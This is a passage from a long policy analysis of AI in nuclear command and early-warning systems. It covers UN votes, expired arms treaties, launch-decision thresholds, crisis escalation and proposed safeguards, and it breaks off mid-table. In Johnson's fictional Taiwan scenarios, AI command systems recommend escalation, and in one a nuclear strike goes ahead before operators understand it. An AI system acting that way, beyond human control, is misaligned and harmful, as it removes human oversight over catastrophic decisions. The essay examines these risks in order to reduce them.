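The last column is perhaps the most important. A promise that "a human" will decide covers that person but not the integrator or the testers. None of these governments has promised to name an official who must explain, before or after a crisis, why the advice was good enough to act on. Secrecy explains some of this reluctance, but a government could name such an official without revealing anything about the software.

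### Two sets of talks, with a gap between them

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. The convention covers conventional weapons, so nuclear command falls outside it. The talks also concentrate on machines that select and attack targets, whereas the software in the false-warning case doesn't attack anything. Nuclear forums deal mostly with warheads, missiles, tests and doctrine, and warning software is too secret for diplomats to discuss there.

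The vote counts of 1 December 2025, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), show how much harder the subject becomes when it involves nuclear weapons.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |

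France and Britain opposed only the nuclear text. The Assembly made a more definite request on autonomous weapons than on nuclear command. It called on the members of the 1980 convention to finish drafting the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to future negotiations.

The United States and Russia voted against all three. Washington had voted for an earlier version of the resolution on military AI in 2024, so its position had hardened. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation, which warned against "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. A year later at Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules on AI, in the same week that Bessent announced the understanding with Xi. The administration apparently accepts an informal bargain with one rival but not rules written by the UN. Such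 a bargain might reduce some risks between Washington and Beijing, but it does nothing for India and Pakistan, which share a border and fought for several days in May 2025.

### A failed conference and an expired treaty

The five-yearly conference that reviews the NPT was the obvious place to take up the Assembly's call for common understandings. It met in spring 2026 and ended on 22 May without an agreed document. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles to try to save it. The delegates still couldn't agree, and a draft that short would have had little room for AI. An agreement would also have left out four nuclear-armed states, since India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

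New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired three months earlier, in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Perry World House blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough to deal with China's build-up as well.

New START contained nothing about AI or warning software. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It also provided for up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges, notices about the movement and status of missiles, a joint commission to settle disputes, and a promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. Much of this had stopped before the treaty ended. Inspections ceased in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the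 treaty expired in February 2026, its legal limits ended, as did any prospect of restoring the lapsed measures under it.

These losses affect the false-warning case indirectly, through what advisers believe before the alarm. An analyst who knows from a Russian notice that certain missiles have gone for maintenance has a reason to doubt software that labels their movement as preparation for an attack. Without such notices, analysts depend more on images, and on whatever reads the images. Advisers rightly take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, so anything that makes a quiet day look like a crisis is dangerous. (A separate agreement of 1988, under which the two countries notify each other of missile launches, never depended on New START.)

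The treaty's end also weakens Russia's case for keeping the subject out of the General Assembly. Russia's delegate wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss AI among themselves, as a matter of strategic stability. The treaty that had given Washington and Moscow a standing commission for discussing their strategic forces ended three months later.

### What a vague promise can still do

The pledges still have some value. They are vague partly because vagueness made agreement possible. To define human control precisely, a government would have to describe its own procedures, and a nuclear-armed state won't reveal those to its enemies. Biden and Xi could agree on one sentence because it revealed nothing about either country's procedures.

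The three Western powers repeated their 2022 formula in 2025, after elections had changed the government in both London and Washington, which is some evidence that officials treat it as settled policy. The American–Chinese wording has proved less durable, if Bessent's "involved" has replaced "control".

Pledges may have most of their effect inside governments. Suppose a tester wants to run the satellite and radar software together, and a manager refuses because of the cost. The tester could argue that the United States has promised human control over "all actions critical to informing" a nuclear decision, and that people cannot control a warning if nobody has looked for its faults. The manager might still refuse, but would now be refusing something the government had promised its allies. There is no public example of anyone using a pledge this way, though any such example would probably not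 be made public.

Supporters of resolution 80/23 make a similar argument about outside pressure. Australia's delegate called it an important "demand signal" about human control, and RSIS values it mainly because it gives diplomats a common reference point and keeps the subject on the agenda. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026) is less optimistic, describing the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states will limit. The voting record supports this view, as nuclear-armed states have resisted the Assembly's disarmament resolutions for decades with few visible consequences.

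Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements between the nuclear powers themselves. It thinks AI in nuclear systems may be easier to cooperate on than most other nuclear or AI questions. It argues that an agreement could keep up with the technology, despite the common objection that AI changes too fast, because what matters is how quickly militaries can absorb it. They do so slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to systems that will still be taking shape for years. This argument is persuasive for warning networks, which take a long time to build and certify, but less so for a planning staff that can start using a new language model within a week.

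According to the same paper, governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, though they haven't yet formally committed to renouncing one. A formal commitment would be worth having, because the Soviet Union once considered a fully automatic system. But governments would give up little by making it, since hardly anyone now proposes to build such a system.

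That promise does harm if people think it solves the whole problem. If a legislator asked whether a human would make the final decision in the false-warning case, officials would truthfully say yes. The legislator might then move on without asking what that human would know.

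## How fast advice and unclear authorship make a crisis harder to control

Even if every government keeps its promise of human control, a human still has to decide whether to launch. In the false-warning case, two sensors agree that Russian missiles are on their way. A president who knew that one model had processed both sensors' data would put the chance of a real attack at about 91%. Whether that justifies a launch depends on what the president would lose by waiting. It also depends on Russia, whose leaders have their own fears and warning systems and will be trying to work out which American moves are deliberate.

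### How sure a president would need to be

Let *p* be the president's belief that the attack is real. Let R be the loss from waiting if it is real, and W the loss from launching if it isn't. Waiting carries an expected loss of p × R, and launching carries one of (1 − p) × W. Launching looks better only when the first is larger than the second, which means

p > W ÷ (W + R)

Suppose a mistaken launch would be nine times as bad as waiting through a real attack, so W is 9 and R is 1. The president should then launch only if at least 90% sure that the attack is real. If secure submarines and a sturdier command network cut R to 0.1, the threshold rises to about 99%. Only the ratio of W to R affects the threshold.

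The table compares three thresholds with the beliefs that different alarms would justify in a severe crisis, on the illustrative error rates used earlier.

| R, when W is 9 | Threshold | One alarm (50%) | Two alarms with a shared fault (91%) | Two independent alarms (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | Wait | Wait | Launch |
| 1 | 90% | Wait | Launch | Launch |
| 18 | 33% | Launch | Launch | Launch |

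The bottom row might describe the leader of a country with a small arsenal, who expects to lose all ability to retaliate if they wait. That leader would launch on a single alarm that was as likely to be false as true.

A secure second strike makes waiting much easier to justify, but it would not be enough in the false-warning case. Nobody on the call knows about the shared model, so the president is 99.9% confident that the attack is real and would launch even with R at 0.1. For a president that confident to wait, R would have to be about a thousandth of W. The submarines help most if someone also tells the president how doubtful the warning is.

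R covers only what a launch could save, such as the silo-based missiles, the ability to send orders, and perhaps some lives if American missiles destroyed Russian weapons still on the ground. Launching cannot stop warheads already in flight, so the people they kill would die either way. A president who thinks "we are about to be destroyed" may wrongly count the whole attack as a loss caused by waiting. If that pushed R up to 9, the threshold would fall to 50%. A briefing that listed expected American deaths beside the option to wait would encourage this mistake, whether a general or a language model had drafted it.

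The threshold also applies only at the deadline. Until minute 17, waiting has very little downside and might bring new evidence, so a belief of 91% at minute 12 is a reason to keep checking.

This calculation uses invented values, and it has moral as well as practical limits. W consists largely of Russian civilians, so a president who counted only American lives would get a lower threshold. Some people would say that killing millions after deterrence has failed serves no purpose that could justify it, and they would wait however certain the attack was. Defenders of nuclear deterrence reply that a state known to hold this view might invite an attack. The formula can't settle that argument. But if software ranks launching above waiting, its ranking must imply some ratio between W and R, even if no engineer entered one, and a president who relied on it would be relying on somebody else's moral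 judgement without knowing whose it was.

### Each side's fear of the other's fear

In the late 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling described what he called the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him. But each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

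A toy calculation shows how much mutual fear can raise each side's estimate of the risk of attack. Suppose two nuclear powers each see a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Each then adds half of the risk it believes the other sees, since a frightened enemy might strike first. Both estimates settle at 10%. If each adds nine-tenths instead, they settle at 50%, although neither country has become more aggressive.

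Faster systems could bring the two sides to that level sooner. If the fraction is nine-tenths, each side's estimate passes 40% after fifteen rounds of mutual reassessment. At one round of intelligence reports a day, diplomats have about two weeks to intervene, and at one an hour they have less than a day. Nobody has measured the fraction for real governments, and it would differ in every crisis.

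AI might also increase the fear by making retaliatory forces easier to find. *Crisis stability*, in which neither side gains by striking first, depends on those forces surviving. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a group of essays in the Texas National Security Review, warns that widespread sensors, AI-processed intelligence and accurate conventional weapons could together threaten mobile nuclear forces without anyone using a nuclear weapon first. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) expects missile trucks to become vulnerable before submarines do. Swarms of reconnaissance drones could look for the trucks while software combined their data with radar and satellite images, but the technologies needed to detect submarines underwater are still immature. A country that saw a rival demonstrate such a swarm might put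 more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning.

Horowitz gives good reasons to doubt that this kind of tracking would allow a disarming strike. The attacker would have to follow every launcher at once across a large country, pass each location to a weapon, and hit the launcher before it moved. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and poor communications, and watching even the known chokepoints would take a huge number of sensors. A leader would have to be very reckless to launch a strike that depended on all of this working.

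But tracking could frighten a country even if it didn't work well enough to use in an attack. R depends on how secure a leader believes their own submarines and missile trucks are, and leaders tend to assume the worst about an enemy's secret programmes. If the US Navy became better at following Russian submarines, Russia's leaders would have more to lose by waiting and would need less certainty of an attack before launching. A false alarm in Russia would then be more dangerous for Americans.

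A computer program has fed this sort of fear before. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm what Soviet leaders already believed about American aggression. Its biased output contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Historians still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were. VRYAN did not use machine learning, but the same thing could happen with any prediction system whose users choose its inputs.

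People also take dangerous risks without help from AI. Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran wargames, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, with military officers, officials and academics as players. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams that had the weapon also launched a nuclear attack. This evidence comes from people playing a game, but it suggests that simply knowing about a weakness in an enemy's command system can be destabilising.

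### When two fast systems meet

A human staff usually takes a while to respond to an alarming report, because people have to draft an answer and deal with objections. Leaders can use this time to talk to each other. Suppose that software lets each side respond to the other's last move in ten minutes, while a message of restraint takes two hours to draft, clear, translate and deliver. The two sides would make twelve moves before the message arrived, and it would describe a situation that no longer existed. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President John Kennedy, but the ships involved were also slow, so the situation changed less in that time.

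Software could also speed up the diplomats' work, since it translates well. But the leaders would still need time to think and to consult people they trust, and better computers would not shorten that time much.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) illustrates the danger with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. China's command software classifies the collision as a provocation and recommends sending surveillance drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's software classifies those moves as aggression and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. Each side's system keeps misreading the other's routine manoeuvres, diplomats can't keep up, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

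The early steps of this scenario are more believable than the last. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so another nuclear power would have to join the war, and the scenario leaves out that decision. Two days is also a long time compared with the seven minutes in the false-warning case. Leaders could make many phone calls in that time, and the scenario works only if they keep accepting their software's recommendations throughout.

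In the second story, an American warship's AI mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and destroys several Chinese assets. China's systems recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the human operators fully understand what is happening. This would break China's promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Johnson presents both stories as aids to thinking, and they aren't evidence of how likely such a war is. He also cites a wargame about Taiwan at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which escalation could quickly get out of control because each side crossed red lines it didn't know the other had. AI could make this existing problem worse.

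One reason to expect surprises is that neither side can rehearse. AI Frontiers argues that governments hide what their military AI can do, so the first real meeting between two such systems will probably take place in a live crisis. Each system may also try to distort the other's picture of reality, a tactic practised in recent Chinese wargames.

The closest real event is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices in minutes. The market recovered, and stock exchanges cancelled some of the trades. The programs could trade without human approval, whereas a military that required it for each step would move more slowly. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can drive each other to extremes that none of their owners wanted, but weak evidence that armed forces would let this happen.

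New weapons are also shortening the time available. According to AI Frontiers, boost-glide missiles such as Russia's Avangard could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. They use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so sensors detect them later, even though they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. That estimate may overstate the loss of warning, because infrared satellites should still see the plume of the rocket that launches the glider. The president would mainly lose radar confirmation. If the radars couldn't find the glider in time, the decision would rest on a single satellite alarm, which in a severe crisis justifies only about 50% confidence that the attack is real.

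Fast planning software could also start a nuclear crisis without anyone noticing. The Arms Control Association describes a conventional war in which software helps choose targets. If its designers used incomplete data, the software might give too little weight to the risk of escalation and recommend attacking a site that also serves the enemy's nuclear command system. If the weapons are also partly autonomous, the planners may assume that someone later in the process will check for this risk, while the operators may assume that the planners already have. The enemy would see an attack on its nuclear command system and might conclude that a first strike was coming, although nobody had decided to threaten one.

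### Working out whether anyone meant it

When a missile hits a radar station, the victim can usually tell which country fired it, but identifying who, if anyone, decided to hit that station is much harder. A president may have ordered the strike, an officer may have approved a list of targets from a decision-support system without noticing what one of them was, or a drone may have malfunctioned. The law may treat all of these as acts of the same state, but the difference matters a great deal in a crisis because the victim is trying to predict what will happen next.

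Unclear authorship weakens threats. When a leader says "cross this line and I will strike", the threat works only if it comes with a promise not to strike if the other side holds back. A leader whose systems might strike anyway can't make that promise. Unclear authorship also makes small signals harder to read. The other side may mistake a limited strike meant as a warning for a glitch and ignore it, leading to a larger strike next. It may also take a real glitch for a warning and respond.

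A hotline connects two people who are each supposed to know what their own forces have just done and be able to stop them. But the person who answers might not know why a drone fired, and engineers might need weeks to find out. This also makes it hard to apologise, because an apology normally includes an explanation and an assurance that the incident won't happen again. Neither is very reassuring while the same unexplained software is running on hundreds of other drones. Horowitz notes that it is hard to show that an event involving software was an accident, and that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is.

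This uncertainty also makes lying easier. Suppose the victim of an attack initially thinks it is equally likely to have been deliberate or accidental, and a state that caused an accident always says so. If deliberate attackers claim an accident only one time in five, hearing the claim should raise the victim's belief in an accident from 50% to 83%. If AI makes the excuse so plausible that deliberate attackers use it every time, the belief stays at 50% even when the claim is true.

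In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it complained that India had not told it immediately. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. That August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. No AI was involved and India admitted the mistake, but its public explanation still changed from equipment failure to human error. The accident happened in peacetime, when Pakistan could wait for an explanation. The Arms Control Association warns that if an autonomous system accidentally damaged a nuclear launcher during a period of high alert, the victim might see the damage as a limited escalation at best, and at worst as the start of a large pre-emptive attack.

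Unclear authorship can sometimes help prevent a war. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War, and officials in Washington who knew kept quiet, partly because admitting it would have brought pressure to respond. A government that wanted to avoid war could similarly accept the claim that a machine was to blame, even without believing it. This would let both sides avoid escalating, but only if both want to and nothing irreplaceable has been destroyed.

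Telling Moscow that the software made a mistake would probably not prevent retaliation in the false-warning case. By about minute 30, the president knows that no Russian warheads have landed and that American missiles will reach Russia between minutes 50 and 60. The president has perhaps 20 minutes to telephone Moscow and explain. The explanation would be true, but an American president who had launched a deliberate first strike would say the same thing to delay the Russian response. The Russian leader would have to decide whether to believe it while the missiles approached. Even a leader who believed it would have strong reasons to launch before the American missiles destroyed Russia's silo-based weapons.

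No one has documented a crisis that escalated because people doubted whether a machine or a human had decided something. The argument is based on how threats and apologies work, with some support from older accidents. Adding opaque software seems unlikely to make such accidents easier to explain.

### Giving up control on purpose

The loss of control described so far is an unwanted side effect. A government might also give up some control deliberately, to make sure it can retaliate or to frighten an enemy.

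The Soviet Union did the first with Perimeter, its system of last resort. In most accounts, including the one in Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, it worked roughly like this:

1. Someone switched the system on, presumably during a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
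4. If it couldn't, it assumed that the leaders were dead and passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Those officers could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missile forces.

Schwartz and Horowitz also call Perimeter "Dead Hand", a name other writers use only for the fully automatic version. Horowitz notes that people disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

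Perimeter could make waiting safer. A Soviet leader who trusted it could wait through a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leadership died. This lowered R in the launch threshold. Perimeter could do this even while the Soviets kept it secret, but such a machine can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it, as the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove* points out.

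Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could use an automated launch system to get its way in a dispute. Nuclear threats between nuclear-armed states are hard to believe, because carrying one out would bring devastating retaliation. Strategists compare such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing a nuclear threat to a computer might work the same way because, as the political scientist Dan Reiter puts it, "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

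They tested this idea on the British public and on Members of Parliament. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, humans remain in control of the launch. In the other, Putin announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

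The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with the same threat under human control.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
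| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39% in both versions) | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the human-controlled threat. Schwartz and Horowitz had told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision under the automated threat. They removed that sentence from the second study because a real system might include an override. The automated threat still seemed more believable, but it no longer made people significantly more willing to back down.

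The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they didn't find it any more believable. The difference was nine percentage points, a net change of about ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study tested neither explanation.

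Making the threat explicit raised MPs' estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons, but automating the threat added almost nothing. Before reading either version, the MPs and the first group of the public read a vague warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* reports that MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat under human control and 39.1% after the automated one. The vague warning always came first, which might have affected the later answers.

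These results deserve to be taken seriously. Some participants were legislators, and Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to defend Estonia, both of which should make people less willing to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which political elites and the public usually responded in similar ways. But MPs don't run a nuclear crisis, and answering a survey is very different from making a decision that could get a city destroyed.

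The study also assumed away what may be the hardest part of such a threat, which is making it believable. Participants were told that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to work out whether Putin was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that verifying such a system would be extremely difficult, since no state would share its code. If automation brings an advantage, every state also has a reason to pretend it has automated without taking the risk. They reply that a threat doesn't have to be completely believable to work, and that people may believe it more readily from a leader who is losing a war or is known to distrust his own army. They call the effects "meaningful but modest", which seems fair.

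Members of the public who feared an accident had good reason to. At the illustrative error rate of one false alarm in 1,000 assessments, an automatic system that relied on one sensor and made an assessment every hour would launch by mistake about once every six weeks. If it required two sensors to agree but they shared a fault, as in the false-warning case, it would launch by mistake about once every fourteen months. With two fully independent sensors, mistaken launches would be more than a century apart on average. The risk a leader takes by automating a threat therefore depends heavily on how independent the sensors are, which the president in the false-warning case doesn't know.

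### Which states might take the risk

Most leaders would probably refuse that bet. The defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own because new weapons leave so little time to respond, but theirs is a small minority view. Peters (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use more AI, but even he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

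Horowitz, who also co-wrote the experiments, thinks a state's willingness to use AI dangerously will depend mainly on its confidence in its second strike. A country that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from an unreliable system that saves a few minutes, but one that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first half hour may accept a much less reliable system. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. American officials have been fairly cautious. In 2016, when the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear forces said of a crewed aircraft, "I like the man in the loop."

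Russia is a problem for this theory. Its missile submarines and mobile launchers make its ability to retaliate much more secure than North Korea's, yet it has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. One of these is Poseidon, an underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz's explanation is that Russia has weaker conventional forces than America, so it may need to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means a secure second strike isn't enough to keep a state cautious. The Estonian scenario suggests the same, because a state that automates a threat to win territory is using the machine to attack, and secure submarines might make it bolder.

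Horowitz and AI Frontiers also appear to disagree about whether dictators would rely on AI. AI Frontiers says that authoritarian leaders are even less likely than elected ones to delegate important decisions. Horowitz says they may embrace AI because they don't trust their own soldiers. Both could be right, since a dictator could keep the decision to launch and automate everything after it. Machines would then replace the people who might refuse the order or notice that it was based on a false warning.

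There isn't enough evidence to test any of this properly. Horowitz admits that the evidence so far barely supports even cautious claims about AI's effect on nuclear stability. His theory fits a handful of countries, but other differences between them could explain the pattern equally well.

Recent American behaviour is somewhat reassuring. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 War on the Rocks article, which argued that keeping a human in the loop would not be enough alone. They now judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as defending nuclear networks from cyberattack, but the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They also see modest progress towards agreement on human control, mainly because China endorsed the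 principle in 2024.

Their assessment makes an automated American launch system look very unlikely in the near future. It offers much less reassurance about crises that begin outside the nuclear chain, because AI used in planning and intelligence analysis can speed up a conventional war and shape what leaders believe about an enemy. Peters also wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate. These models could help planners see dangers they had missed, but the commercial ones tested so far often give different answers to the same question.

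### Whether better warning would calm a crisis

AI could also make a crisis easier to control. Horowitz argues that if software recognised a launch faster, leaders would have more time to think and would feel less pressure to act on a false warning. Better warning might also reduce the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, because a country that trusts its sensors has less reason to worry about missing an attack.

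Fewer false alarms would make each alarm better evidence of an attack. Whether leaders would use the extra minutes to think depends on psychology and procedure, and nobody has tested it in a nuclear command system.

People also have to trust a good system about as much as it deserves. Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even while it is improving, and with experience their trust comes to match its real performance. His example of too little trust is the American Civil War, when Union generals distrusted repeating rifles that already worked well. He adds that slightly too much distrust could be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias. Some technologies skip these stages, so the stages are a rough guide at best.

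Better warning would also have to reach both sides. Suppose American software improved until it almost never raised a false alarm, while Russia's warning system stayed as it was. The United States would be much less likely to launch by mistake. But Russia's leaders would still rely on their own sensors, and they could not check how good the American software was. If American tracking of their submarines improved at the same time, they would have more to lose by waiting and no better evidence about whether an attack was real.

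## Which safeguards would restore time and accountability

In the false-warning case, the president has seven minutes to decide. Two sensors share a model, but nobody on the call knows this, and afterwards nobody can fully explain the warning. Specialists have proposed remedies for all of these problems. In the table, "none known" means no nuclear-armed state has announced such a measure.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Who would answer for it | Adopted so far | Could another state tell? |
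|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending reliance on launch under attack | A deadline set by missile flight times | Head of state | Britain and France have no missile silos to protect | Only if silos disappear |
| Minimum time to deliberate | Saved minutes that go to speed | Head of state, and the officer running the call | None known | No |
| A warning channel without AI | Faults shared between sensors | Official in charge of the warning system's design | Separate sensors, but no known promise to keep one free of AI | No |
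| A numerical limit on accidental launches | Promises too vague to test | Whoever signs the risk estimate | None known | It could study the method but not the result |
| Fail-safe reviews | Faults nobody was told to look for | The reviewers and the minister who receives their report | United States, 2022 | It could tell that a review had happened |
| Named certifiers and records | Blame spread over many people | The certifier | None known for nuclear warning | It could learn the name but not see the records |
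| Exercises with wrong advice | Automation bias | The commander who runs them | None known | Partly, since large exercises are visible |
| Incident notices and shared definitions | Doubt about who or what decided | Officials at each end of the channel | US–China channel agreed in September 2026 | Yes, by using it |

### More time

Ending reliance on launch under attack would prevent the mistaken launch even if nobody found the shared model. A president who had planned to wait would not need to understand any software to learn whether the attack was real, because Russian warheads would have started to land by about minute 30 if it was. If it was real and the president then gave the order, American submarines would fire at around minute 50.

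The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a country could act alone by getting rid of the missiles most vulnerable to a first strike, such as those in silos, which would remove the need to launch them on warning. He leaves open whether it should. A milder measure would keep the silos and the option to launch early, but have staff rehearse waiting as often as launching.

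A country that waits before launching might lose its silo-based missiles, and it would have to pay for a command network that still worked after the first detonations. So far governments have preferred to keep the option of launching on warning. Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding on to launch-on-warning postures more firmly, but they think shared worry about AI-generated warnings could give governments a reason to discuss these postures.

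A minimum period for deliberation is a bigger step than it sounds. If it is long enough to matter, it comes close to giving up launch under attack, and its supporters should admit this. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* credits a 2025 meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago with specific proposals for preserving decision time. On Blair's timetable, a minimum of ten minutes after the briefing would move the earliest possible order to minute 20. Land-based missiles leave their silos five to ten minutes after an order, so they would launch just as the first warheads arrived.

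A more modest rule would forbid any launch order before the ground radars have had time to confirm the attack, at about minute 15. It would barely constrain the response to land-based missiles, since the decision isn't due until minute 17. It would also ensure that any minutes AI saved went to deliberation. But missiles from a submarine near the coast could land before minute 15, so the rule would need an exception for them, and that exception would also cover a false alarm that looked like a submarine attack. A president with sole authority could also waive the rule during the call. In the false-warning case, the radars would appear to confirm the attack, because their data pass through the faulty model.

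A safeguard could also give the president time to correct a mistake after the launch. By minute 30 the president knows that the warning was false, and the American missiles still have 20 minutes or more to fly. Lin mentions a mechanism for disabling accidentally launched missiles as an example of a safeguard that limits the damage from a failure. The United States has no such mechanism. If it built one, an enemy who stole the disabling code could stop a real retaliation.

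### A warning channel without AI

A military could keep sensor errors independent by sending one sensor's data to the officers through conventional software written by a different team, and displaying that data on a separate screen. Someone on the conference call would report what that screen showed before anyone mentioned the combined assessment.

In the false-warning case, suppose the satellite reports an attack but a fully independent radar reports no missiles after having enough time to detect them. With the illustrative error rates for a severe crisis, the chance of a real attack is then about 1%, compared with the 99.9% the president believes when both sensors seem to agree. A 1% chance is below every launch threshold calculated earlier, so the president should wait.

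Keeping the channels independent matters more than keeping AI out of them. The computer that failed in 1980 contained no machine learning, yet it put false missiles on several screens at once. Two different AI models could also fail together if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. Keeping AI out of one channel is just the simplest way to rule out one kind of shared fault, and a non-specialist can check whether anyone has broken the rule.

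Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the 1979 NORAD alarm as a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report. But the result would depend on which data the system received. In 1979 the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The system could have detected that the warning displays contradicted the sensors if it received data directly from the sensors, but not if it received only the display data.

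The separate channel would need money and staff, and it might raise more false alarms than a channel with better filtering. Agahi argues for AI here because technical failures caused several past alarms and software could help operators recognise a faulty sensor. The two ideas are compatible if the AI can comment on the separate channel's readings but can't change or hide them.

The Arms Control Association proposes physically disconnecting warning algorithms from launch authority and adding automated "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. These measures would prevent a machine from starting a war by itself, but they would not help in the false-warning case, where a human approves the launch. The association also proposes keeping AI out of nuclear target selection, including during a war. This is more relevant to that case because it would remove the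 software that ranks the president's options.

### A limit on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, object that requiring a "human in the loop" prescribes a feature of the system without establishing how safe the result is. They want the United States and China to agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then to set measurable targets, such as an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

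The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators originally told operators which safety features a reactor must have. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to estimate how likely accidents were, and interest in such estimates grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this approach with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, where the designer may choose a ripcord or an automatic device.

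To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree. They start with one fault, such as software reporting a threat that doesn't exist, and trace each safeguard that might stop it. A backup system might correct the data, or an operator might check the original sensor reading. The risk from that fault is the chance that it occurs and every safeguard fails. Analysts then add up the risks from all the starting faults and compare the total with the limit.

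The numbers from the false-warning case show how this would work. Suppose the warning system makes one assessment an hour and officers fail to recognise one double false alarm in 100. Suppose the president then launches in one case out of 100 after checking independently, or in one out of two after trusting the officers. The table gives the yearly chance of an accidental launch.

| | President checks independently | President trusts the officers |
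|---|---|---|
| Sensors share a fault | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 230 |
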